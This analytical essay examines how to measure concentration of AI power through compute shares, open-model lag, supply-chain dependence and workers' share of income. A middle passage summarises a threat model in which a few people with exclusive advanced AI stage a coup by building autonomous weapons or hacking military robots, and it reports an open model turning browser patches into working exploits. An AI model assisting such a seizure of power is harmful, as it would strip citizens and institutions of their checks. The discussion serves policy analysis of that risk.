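Antitrust agencies calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding up the squares. In the example from the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, four firms have shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, so the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. Squaring makes large firms count for more. The index is close to zero when many small firms share a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it.

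According to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A merger that raises the index by more than 100 points, to a level above 1,800, is likely to draw a challenge. A merger of two firms raises the index by twice the product of their percentage shares, so combining firms with 10 and 5 percent of the market would add 100 points.

Under the 2010 guidelines, a market had to exceed 2,500 to count as highly concentrated, according to the US Department of Justice's explanation at the time. Quillian and Nabili (2025), in *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*, point out that the 2023 guidelines restored the pre-2010 threshold. The Global Legal Post reports that the second Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines.

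If the five developers are the whole market, their index is about 2,200. That is highly concentrated under current rules, though it would have been only moderately concentrated under the 2010 rules. Almost all of that score comes from counting only five developers. The minimum for five firms, reached when their shares are equal, is 2,000, which is already above the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. The developers' unequal shares add only about 200 points.

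The alternative is to divide by all the AI compute in the world. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, the same date as the estimates of use. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six.

| What counts as the market | Combined share of the five | Their contribution to the index |
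|---|---|---|
| The five developers only | 100% | 2,200 |
| 12 million in operation | 51% | 580 |
| 16 million in operation | 38% | 330 |
| 20 million sold | 31% | 210 |

All four rows describe the same chips in the same month. The two middle rows best match a world total, because the developers' figures cover chips in operation, while the 20 million figure includes chips still in boxes.

The lower three rows are also only contributions to the full index, which depends on who uses the rest of the 20 million. Nobody has worked that out. The rest would add almost nothing if it were split among thousands of small users, but about 4,800 points if one government secretly used all of it.

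Ownership of AI chips is moderately concentrated on the American scale for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Google's quarter of the world total contributes about 625 points on its own. The five largest owners together contribute between 1,150 and 1,500, depending on how their combined share, minus Google's and Meta's, is split among Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

The right number depends on the question. Counting only the five developers makes sense for asking how much choice the customers of leading American labs have. For extreme power concentration, the world total is more relevant, because compute outside the five labs could be used to support a rival or resist a takeover. The 1,800 threshold means little for that question, because antitrust agencies use it to judge whether a merger would harm competition, and nobody has shown that a political system changes when an index of chips passes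 it.

The index is more useful for tracking change, provided that the denominator is defined the same way each time. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. If the two companies split that share equally, their contribution to the index rises from 200 to 3,200. Epoch AI doubts that such growth could continue without an economic transformation. But large data centers take time to build and companies announce many of the contracts in advance, so compute shares can give more warning than most measures of control.

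Shares of computing power can also overstate the lead of whoever has the most. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Moonshot trained its model with less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-5. Shares of computing power also don't measure access to models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K2.5.

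### How far open models lag behind

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer or its partners, who can refuse the requests, raise the price or withdraw the model. A welfare agency that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is much harder for a vendor to pressure, because nobody can take the model away. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones measures how long a capability stays under the control of a few companies.

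Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

This method favors open models. An open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 percent of the comparisons Epoch AI makes by resampling test results. If its central score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. The average capability gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

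Developers of open models may also tune them more heavily to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. Half a year is therefore a safer summary of the gap than four months.

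How far open-weight models lag behind the strongest models differs between skills. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag on cyberattack tests at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

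A lag measured in months can also hide a growing gap in capability. If AI progress speeds up, a model that stays six months behind falls further behind in what it can do. Analysts who care about power should report the capability gap alongside the lag.

### Models that stay inside the company

All of these estimates compare open models with closed ones that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading labs do not always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a company uses a new model internally for five months before releasing it, and open models trail released ones by six months, then people who depend on open models are eleven months behind the company's staff, even though the published lag is six months.

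No one regularly publishes a measure of this internal gap. Constructing one would require the dates when staff first used each model for serious work, when outside evaluators got access to it, and when customers did. Outsiders can reliably see only the customer release date unless the company publishes the others.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, explains why the gap could matter far beyond commercial advantage. It concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. If such a system were as efficient as the human brain, an AI company could probably run millions of copies by 2030. Organizations can use these systems to check each other if many of them have access, but if only a few people do, those people command more skilled labor than everyone who might oppose them.

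They might use it to develop autonomous weapons without human engineers, any of whom could have reported the plan, or to hack into robots that the state's military already uses. They could also attempt a more traditional coup with much better planning, including advice on the legal weaknesses of constitutional safeguards. None of this requires defeating a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

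The argument matters for measurement because an advantage may widen by itself. Once AI does AI research better than people, the project with the best model improves faster than its rivals, so a small gap could become a large one between two annual reports.

Second, exclusivity can arise within a company as well as between companies. A chief executive might restrict the newest model to a few people, citing security or productivity. The five developers' compute index would stay at 2,200, and the open-weight lag would not change because it never included the new model. The internal gap would reflect the restriction, as would a count of the people who can use the strongest model without anyone else's permission.

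The argument depends on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published it. Having several similar companies also makes a seizure of power harder, though Forethought thinks a serious risk remains, because executives or officials could still exploit their positions. That seems right to me only in part—rivals

 with comparable systems are a real check, but only if they notice what is happening and a government can still act on the warning.

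### When wider access is not safer

Shortening every lag would leave less time for anyone to seize power through exclusive access to the strongest model, but it would also give criminals and hostile states that model sooner. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. AISI adds that releasing a dangerous open-weight model is irreversible. Users can strip out its safeguards, and no developer can monitor or recall the copies.

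From this point of view, a lag helps defenders who have access to the best closed models, because they can look for weaknesses for several months before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If the cyber lag fell from 8 months to 5, power would spread more widely, but hospitals would have less time to fix their software.

Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend against a breach by OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, also quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

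Papadatos has the better argument where defenders are slow, but it applies to particular capabilities rather than to open models in general. For example, an open-weight model that drafts excellent benefit appeals gives applicants more power and helps few criminals. Analysts should therefore measure the lag separately for each kind of capability, because a short lag is mostly good in legal reasoning but mixed at best in cyberattacks.

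Another reply is that exclusive access can be broken up without publishing the weights. Forethought recommends that AI companies share their capabilities with multiple independent stakeholders and disclose what their models can do and how they use their compute. Anthropic has tried a limited version of sharing through Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners privileged access to its Mythos model for defensive work. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* names Apple, AWS, Google and JP Morgan Chase among them. It also argues that Mythos makes coordinated attacks on important digital infrastructure possible for a smaller group with less expertise, which is a reason both to restrict the model and to worry about whoever has it.

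Such a program would raise a count of organizations with access, but the count needs some detail to be informative. The four partners named are all large American companies, and Anthropic chose them. A court, a foreign government or a group representing benefit applicants might use the same model to check very different things. Partners also keep their access only as long as the developer allows it, whereas anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them after a dispute.

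## Market shares and maps of dependence between organizations

Like the Glasswing partners, most organizations that use AI get access from a supplier they do not control, and that supplier can change the terms. How much this matters depends on whether they could switch suppliers. Market shares give a rough idea of how many alternatives exist, and maps of the deals between organizations are meant to show who depends on whom.

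### Which market?

The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* divides the AI business into five markets: chips and the equipment for making them, cloud infrastructure, data, foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) and applications. The welfare agency buys only an application, but its vendor pays for a model, the model's developer rents machines, and the owner of those machines buys chips. A shortage of suppliers at any of these steps can affect the agency, even if a dozen vendors compete for its contract.

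In 2023, according to figures cited by the OECD, Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for GPUs, the chips used for most AI, and the three largest cloud providers had 74 percent of the cloud market. The cloud figure covers all cloud computing, so it is only a rough guide to these providers' share of cloud computing for AI. The OECD found market shares for models hard to obtain, so it tracked the number of developers and their prices instead.

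Competition authorities have also looked at particular deals and firms. The US Federal Trade Commission studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers and their effect on access to computing power (Akimitsu, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows stricter rules and covers Google's AI-written answers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) includes this decision in a database of thousands of entries. Google's measured share depends heavily on the choice of market. Google dominates search, which includes its AI answers, but is a distant third in selling businesses direct access to language models.

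### Who counted the 88 percent

Businesses usually build AI into their own software through a programming interface, or API, which sends requests straight to a developer's model. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimate in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that three developers had 88 percent of this market in 2025: Anthropic with 40 percent, OpenAI with 27 and Google with 21. They published the estimate for Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

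The market shares are estimates of spending, based on a survey of 495 American decision-makers about their use of AI. Respondents reported what share of their AI work ran on each model. The researchers weighted the answers by the scale of each company and compared the results with published financial figures where they could.

Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, got a different result when they surveyed 100 large companies for Andreessen Horowitz, a rival investor that has invested in OpenAI. They found that OpenAI had about 56 percent of spending. In each firm's survey, the company it had invested in came first. Bias could explain this, but so could the fact that Wang and colleagues left out AI coding startups, since coding is where Anthropic is strongest. I would not rely on either figure alone.

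Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) continues the series. On the same web page, Menlo congratulates Anthropic on its stock market listing "from your partners". The Chinese business press also reported the new market shares, including in 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. The last column below is the sum of the squares of the three named shares, so it gives the lowest possible value of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

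| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Everyone else | Minimum index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | 7% | 31% | 2,690 |
| 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 12% | 2,770 |
| 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% | 5% | 4,070 |

All three values are well above 1,800, the American line for a highly concentrated market.

Shares of spending can differ greatly from shares of use. In September 2026, open-weight models accounted for 19 percent of the tokens (the small chunks of text that developers bill by) processed for American businesses, but only 4 percent of the spending. They cost about 13 cents per million tokens on average, compared with 70 cents for closed models. A company that moved all its work to a cheap open model would therefore make up very little of the recorded spending.

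Neither share measures how hard a supplier is to leave. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on a survey of the platforms companies use to build and coordinate AI agents. Of 162 companies that named a main platform in August 2026, 33 percent chose OpenAI's and only 11 percent chose Anthropic's, although Anthropic was well ahead in Menlo's spending figures a month later. The sample is small, but platform share is closer to a measure of dependence than spending share is, because rebuilding everything on a new platform could take months, while swapping one model for another may take an afternoon.

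### Concentrated markets and closed ones

A concentrated market has few sellers, while a closed market is one that rivals cannot enter or customers cannot leave. Even a company with 90 percent of sales has a reason to keep its prices down if rivals can enter cheaply, whereas five companies may be able to treat their customers badly for decades if entry is impossible. The OECD considers openness over time more important than concentration.

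New developers of leading AI models face many barriers to entry. Training a model costs a great deal before the first sale, and the necessary chips and specialists are scarce. A developer that already has many users also learns from their data to improve its model, which attracts more users. Cloud companies that make their own models can bundle them with cloud services or favor their own products.

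Still, the number of developers with language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The OECD also tracks which models offer the best quality at their price. The number of developers with such a model rose from two to eight in three years, and developers stay in this group for only a few months. The price of a given level of quality fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026.

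Menlo's table is less encouraging. The three leading companies do compete, since first place changed hands within two years, but the combined share of all other companies fell from 31 percent to 5 percent, which left little room for a fourth.

Falling prices are weaker evidence of openness than they look, because they reflect the cost of a fixed level of quality. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists prices from $4.25 to $50 per million output tokens on one day in July, so the strongest models can still be expensive. The OECD adds that AI agents use far more tokens per task, which can raise the total bill even as the unit price falls.

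The evidence on whether customers can leave is mixed too. Wang and colleagues found that 81 percent of large companies used or tested at least three families of models, but that switching costs were rising. Open-weight models should make leaving easier, since a company can train them further to suit its own needs. But according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), Menlo found that only 10 percent of AI developers train models further, and 91 percent of those rely on outside partners to do it.

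### Chokepoints further up the chain

Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, scores AI's inputs on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, all the way from models to the metals in chips. These are the main values, as of July 2026:

| Input | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 19% (one developer) | 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
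| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

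Akimitsu uses three conventions to keep the scores conservative:

- Small producers that a source lumps together as "other" stay in the market total but add nothing to the index. TSMC's 90 percent gives 90² = 8,100, and the true value is at most 8,200, which it would reach if a single rival had the remaining 10 percent.
- The market total is the published one, or the sum of the listed producers if that is larger.
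- When the US Geological Survey revises a year's mineral figures, the later edition counts.

Each number also has a label for how directly anyone observed it, from "measured" down to "proxy".

The figure for models is a proxy, and I think it is the weakest in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, whose customers are probably more willing than most to switch. The same calculation with Menlo's 2026 shares gives 4,070, about the same as the score for memory chips, so Akimitsu's conclusion that models are the least concentrated layer depends heavily on which customers one counts. The scores for gallium and circuit-printing machines do not have this problem.

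The table also mixes companies with countries. China may have many competing refineries, but it counts as one actor because its government can stop them all from exporting. By Akimitsu's count of model releases, grouping AI developers by country instead of by company raises the index from around 500 to above 5,000, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

A high score gives sellers of some inputs little power over the final product's price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ percent. If gallium were a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would raise the cost of the chip by 0.1 percent. But a chip that needs gallium cannot be made without it, so the seller's power comes from being able to refuse to sell. China required export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United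 States in 2024.

How long such power lasts depends on how fast buyers can replace the supplier, which the index does not measure. Gallium is a byproduct of aluminum ore, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing ore and zinc processing could yield five times current production if plants installed the equipment to extract it. Cobalt refining scores 6,241 on the index, but batteries without cobalt already had more than 55 percent of the electric car market in 2025. By contrast, only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. For anyone worried about irreversible power, the time needed to replace a supplier would be more useful to know than the supplier's market share.

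### A map made from news stories

Cen and colleagues map relationships between organizations instead of measuring one market at a time. They start from 36 seed organizations, mostly large model providers such as OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. For each one, a program searches Google for words such as "partnership" and "acquisition", month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. These searches found more than 13,000 documents. A language model then reads each document twice and lists every relationship in it, including the two parties, the type of relationship and which party supplies the other.

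The map covers about 9,700 organizations and other actors. Cen and colleagues reduced this to 4,520 by removing individual people, unclear ties and actors that appeared fewer than three times. They also checked 50 random relationships by hand. Forty-five were right in every detail, one had the wrong status, and four had sources that could no longer be checked. Most of the relationships on the map are therefore probably correct, but this check can't detect what is missing.

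The simplest way to rank the actors is by degree, the number of ties each one has, and Google leads with 1,345. PageRank, which Google's founders invented to rank web pages, gives more weight to ties with well-connected actors. OpenAI ranks first on this measure, and its position may reflect its investors and suppliers as much as the customers who depend on it.

Cen and colleagues calculate upstream rank from the direction of supply, using a method called SpringRank. The method treats each supply tie as a spring that pushes the supplier one level above its customer, and an organization's rank is its height when all the springs come to rest. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, ranks at the top, and the United States government ranks near the bottom.

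The US government ranks near the bottom because it buys AI and supplies little of it, but its low rank does not mean it has little power. The database also records that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia was allowed to sell them in China. Washington could therefore veto one of the largest purchases on the map, and a ranking based on supply does not measure that power.

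### Why 540 is not a low score

Among the 3,677 companies on the map, the top 10 percent held about 80 percent of the ties. Hardware was the most concentrated part, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 0.054, or 540 on the usual scale of 10,000. Antitrust lawyers would call a market with that score unconcentrated, but in an index of GPU sales, Nvidia's 90 percent share alone would contribute 8,100 points.

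A market index is calculated from each company's share of sales, while this index uses each company's share of reported relationships. Suppose one company sells all the world's chips to 99 customers, with one reported deal each. The market index is 10,000. If each deal counts once for the seller and once for the buyer, the seller has only half of the total, and the relationship index is about 2,500. It is lower still if the customers also have deals with each other.

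A huge contract also counts the same as a small trial. But a widely reported tie can count many times, because it is counted again in each month with a new report of it. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, appear together in all 48 months, usually as investor, supplier and partner at once. Cen and colleagues say that weighting companies by revenue would probably show more concentration.

The 80 percent figure also needs some caution, because the program searched for 36 organizations by name, and these were bound to have many ties. Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The share held by the top 10 percent has tended to grow since late 2023, but so has the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same concentration index, which indicates less concentration.

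### Who could cut off whom

The map is more useful for tracing particular chains of dependence than for its totals. One entry describes ByteDance using OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft, which suggests that either American company could interrupt the service. Other entries show that Scale AI, which prepares training data, was working for Google when Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025. The purchase gave a competitor nearly half of one of Google's suppliers, which a table of market shares would not show.

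A supplier can use a cut-off as a threat only if the customer has no quick replacement and the supplier can withstand losing the customer. The number of ties between organizations doesn't show whether either condition holds. Cen and colleagues look for chokepoints by counting an organization's links to other clusters. ASML is not among their top ten for hardware, although Akimitsu gives its market the highest possible score. ASML probably has too few customers to rank high on this count, even though the whole industry needs its machines.

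AI providers also depend on their customers. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, finds from the spending data of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Those few customers could do the two companies real damage by leaving together, but the welfare agency is unlikely to be one of them.

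Chin and colleagues argue that staying in control requires enough capacity to deal with disturbances. By that standard, if two agencies were cut off by the same supplier, the one with a second model ready and staff who can still assess claims may keep control, while the one with no reserve would lose it. A map of dependence would show the two agencies as identical. An auditor could distinguish them by asking how many days each could keep deciding claims if a given supplier stopped.

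Private contracts are the largest gap in the map, because press releases rarely include the terms that matter most for control, such as who may end a deal and how much notice they must give. The searches were in English, so the map misses most deals reported only in Chinese. It also covers only organizations, which leaves out the applicant, the caseworker and the workers who label training data.

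### Are these markets still open?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that apparent competition in AI has done little to change which companies dominate. New companies seemed ready to disrupt the market in 2023, but two years later the institute found much the same main companies: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google). Cloud companies profit from AI whichever model wins, and they control the machines that any challenger needs.

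Others see the same market as open, at least for models. Akimitsu calls models the most contestable layer, and the OECD points to new developers, falling prices and frequent changes of leader. The disagreement is largely about whether a company that depends on the largest technology companies for money and computing power counts as their rival. In Menlo's figures, Anthropic's share rose from 12 to 55 percent. This can be read as a newcomer beating Google, or as a success for Google and another of the largest cloud companies, because Anthropic depends on both.

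I find AI Now more convincing on infrastructure than on models. Anthropic rents infrastructure from Amazon, Google and xAI, so it can bargain with its suppliers, but all three are large American companies with their own models. On models, AI Now's list of key players omits Chinese developers, who now receive 89 percent of what American businesses spend on open models. Its claim that AI lacked a consistent source of revenue is also outdated, since Menlo estimates business spending on deployed AI at an annual rate of $177 billion. The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, so it and AI Now are closer on the facts than their tone suggests.

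AI Now also argues that automated systems give power to the organizations that deploy them and leave people unable to contest the decisions made about them. An open market would not fix this, because vendors competing for the welfare agency's contract might well compete on how cheaply they can refuse claims, and applicants cannot go to another agency.

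## The share of income that goes to workers

If a welfare agency's caseworkers all stop work, nobody decides the claims, and the managers have to negotiate. A disabled applicant lacks this leverage because they have nothing to withhold from the agency. The labor share, the part of an economy's income paid for work rather than to owners of capital, might indicate how much of this leverage workers have across a whole country. The US government publishes it every quarter, and in 2026 it fell to the lowest level on record.

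### What counts as pay

The labor share is total pay divided by total income. Pay is harder to define than income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) counts wages, salaries, taxes and employers' contributions to benefit plans as pay. It covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of US output.

Self-employed people's income is hard to divide between labor and capital because it mixes pay for work with profit from ownership. The bureau assumes that their work earns the same hourly pay as that of employees in the same sector. Suppose those employees earn $35 an hour and a baker who owns a shop works 2,000 hours a year. The first $70,000 of the shop's income counts as pay and the rest as profit. If the shop made only $50,000, the bureau would still record $70,000 of pay, along with a $20,000 loss from ownership.

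A simpler method leaves the self-employed out of the pay total. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives a labor share of this kind, 49.6 percent of all US income in the third quarter of 2026. This measure falls whenever a company turns employees into contractors, even if they do the same work for the same money.

Many AI companies also pay their staff partly in shares. US statistics generally count these as pay when the employee gains full ownership. If an engineer's shares are worth $200,000 on that day and later sell for $1 million, the other $800,000 is a capital gain, which is not part of national income. The figures therefore count the engineer as a worker even when the engineer is also becoming a substantial owner.

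### A fall that began before modern AI

The US share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* puts it at 63.9 percent in early 2000 and 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. AI did not start this fall, and about three quarters of it had happened by early 2025, when the share was 55.3 percent (Scheid, 2026).

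The share of income that goes to workers, counting only employees' earnings, is on course for its first year below half since records began in 1929. Far more Americans worked for themselves in 1929, many of them on farms, and this measure leaves out their earnings. Employees now make up much more of the workforce than they did then, yet they receive a smaller share of income.

The employee share averaged 52 percent across 273 European regions between 2000 and 2017. It generally declined over those years, with a temporary peak during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Profits tend to fall faster than pay in a recession, so the share can rise while people are losing their jobs.

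Rising prices contributed more than twice as much as rising productivity to the latest drop in the US labor share, and a price rise is not evidence that machines replaced workers. Higher hourly pay raises the labor share, while higher output per hour and higher prices for that output lower it. In the August figures for all US businesses, hourly pay had risen 3.6 percent in a year, output per hour 2.1 percent and prices 4.7 percent. Pay would have had to rise about 6.9 percent to keep the labor share from falling.

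Statisticians also revise these numbers heavily. The August figures implied that the business share had fallen 3.2 percent over that year, but by November, revised rates for the same four quarters in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) series implied a fall of only 1.8 percent. The series then fell at an annual rate of 2.9 percent in the third quarter, or roughly 0.4 percentage points in three months.

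### When workers can afford to walk out

Kulveit and colleagues treat workers' share of income as a sign of how much the economy still needs people. Under relative disempowerment, this share gradually falls toward zero while people live on investments, redistribution or a basic income. They describe the US share as remarkably stable at around 60 percent for over a century, but this is hard to reconcile with the official business figures since 2001.

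Economic theory partly supports this reading of the share. In a competitive market, employers hire until the last worker adds output worth just the wage. The labor share, as a fraction, then equals the percentage drop in output when the amount of work falls by 1 percent. That drop is 0.6 percent if the labor share is 60 percent, but only 0.05 percent if the share is 5 percent.

But a strike can remove nearly all the work at once, and the effect of that may be very different. Suppose output rises from 100 to 120 and pay from 60 to 66. Workers earn 10 percent more, but their share falls from 60 to 55 percent because owners' income has risen from 40 to 54. The leverage workers have left depends on what the machines can produce without them:

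| | Before | After, if machines need workers | After, if machines alone can produce 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Pay | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Labor share | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| Owners' income in normal times | 40 | 54 | 54 |
| Owners' income during a strike | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| What a strike costs the owners | 40 | 54 | 14 |

In the middle column, workers' share of income has fallen but their leverage has grown, because a strike now costs the owners more. In the last column, the labor share is the same as in the middle one, but workers have lost most of their leverage. Dahl's subtraction would show this difference, but national accounts don't, because they record only what happened while everyone was at work.

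The share can also mislead about how much leverage small groups have. If AI did nearly everything and pay fell to 5 percent of income, the few technicians who kept the power running might still be able to stop the economy, much as China can by withholding gallium. They would have enormous leverage, while everyone else would have none. Conversely, office staff can still draw full salaries when software could already replace them but management hasn't made the switch, and they would have little leverage if they went on strike.

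### Looking for AI's part in the decline

*AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) reviews research that attributes the fall in workers' share of income to other causes, including globalization, weaker unions, an aging population and the rise of very profitable "superstar" firms that employ few people. By one influential estimate, cheaper investment goods, above all computers, explain about half of the global fall since the 1980s.

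To isolate AI's effect, Minniti and colleagues counted AI patent applications at the European Patent Office and assigned them to the 273 regions by the applicant's location. They then tested whether a region's labor share fell as its stock of AI patents per worker grew. They controlled for each region's permanent characteristics and for shocks common to all regions in a year. Different versions of the model also controlled for other patents, research spending, physical capital and productivity.

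Each doubling of AI patents per worker was associated with a 0.5 to 1.6 percent lower labor share. These are percentages of the share itself, so a 1 percent fall would take it from 52 percent of income to about 51.5 percent. Minniti and colleagues estimate that AI may have lowered the share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points over the whole period, far less than the 11-point fall in the United States since 2000.

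The result is plausible but is weak evidence about the present, because the data end in 2017, before generative AI. The median region had only 0.7 AI patents per million workers, so a doubling there is a very small increase. Most workers will encounter AI where companies use it, but patents show where companies invent it. A firm may also book its profits in the region where it files its patents, which would lower the labor share there without changing anyone's job. Minniti and colleagues control for physical capital partly to capture the use of AI, but physical capital is a crude proxy for the use of software.

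### Does the boom make it worse?

The economist Paul Krugman expects workers' share of income to fall faster. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), he explains that AI investment is crowding out other investment, especially in housing and manufacturing. Data centers use vast amounts of capital and employ very few people, so moving money into them from factories or offices reduces the demand for labor. He expects slower wage growth, and conceivably falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment.

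This argument would hold even if AI replaced no workers and the data centers turned out to be useless. The effect could reverse if the boom ended and the money went back into housing. A fall in the labor share for this reason would hurt workers now, but it would be poor evidence that the economy no longer depended on their labor.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made a serious case in 2017 that labor can keep a substantial share of income even when machines do almost everything, because spending shifts toward whatever remains scarce. Suppose assessing a home-care claim requires $50 of paperwork and a $50 home visit by a nurse. If AI cuts the cost of the paperwork to $5, the nurse's visit goes from half of the total cost to 91 percent of it. The argument works as long as machines cannot do some essential tasks, so it fails in this example if a robot can make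 the visit.

*Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) leaves both outcomes open, including one in which lower- and middle-income workers gain the most. Krugman's argument seems stronger for the next few years, since the investment is already happening and labor's share of income is already falling. Over several decades, the outcome depends mostly on how many essential tasks machines still can't do, and that can't be determined from past labor shares.

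Krugman also explains why a falling labor share matters for the concentration of power. A worker with a small pension fund owns some capital, but a small class of extremely wealthy people owns far more, so income that moves from labor to capital goes mostly to them and adds to their political influence. If every household held an equal stake in the AI companies, the same fall in the labor share would not concentrate income. Anyone using the labor share to track extreme power concentration therefore also needs figures on who owns the capital.

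### Young workers as an early signal

Hiring can change well before national income does. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

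They found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, it grew about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

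The employment gap for young workers was 15 percent in July 2025, and there was no comparable gap for experienced workers. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly complements the worker.

Google economists instead blamed the gap on interest rates (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked and remains when they exclude technology firms. They also acknowledge that exposed and less exposed jobs had somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks after controlling for education, and that it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

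Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite more than a dozen other studies of the question, with varying results. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that some researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year, so any slowdown that began earlier in 2022 probably had another cause.

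Even if AI caused the whole American gap, the labor share would barely change. Suppose young people in exposed jobs earned 2 percent of all pay and lost 19 percent of that. Total pay would fall by 0.4 percent, which would lower the labor share from 52.8 percent to 52.6 percent, a change smaller than some ordinary revisions to the figure.

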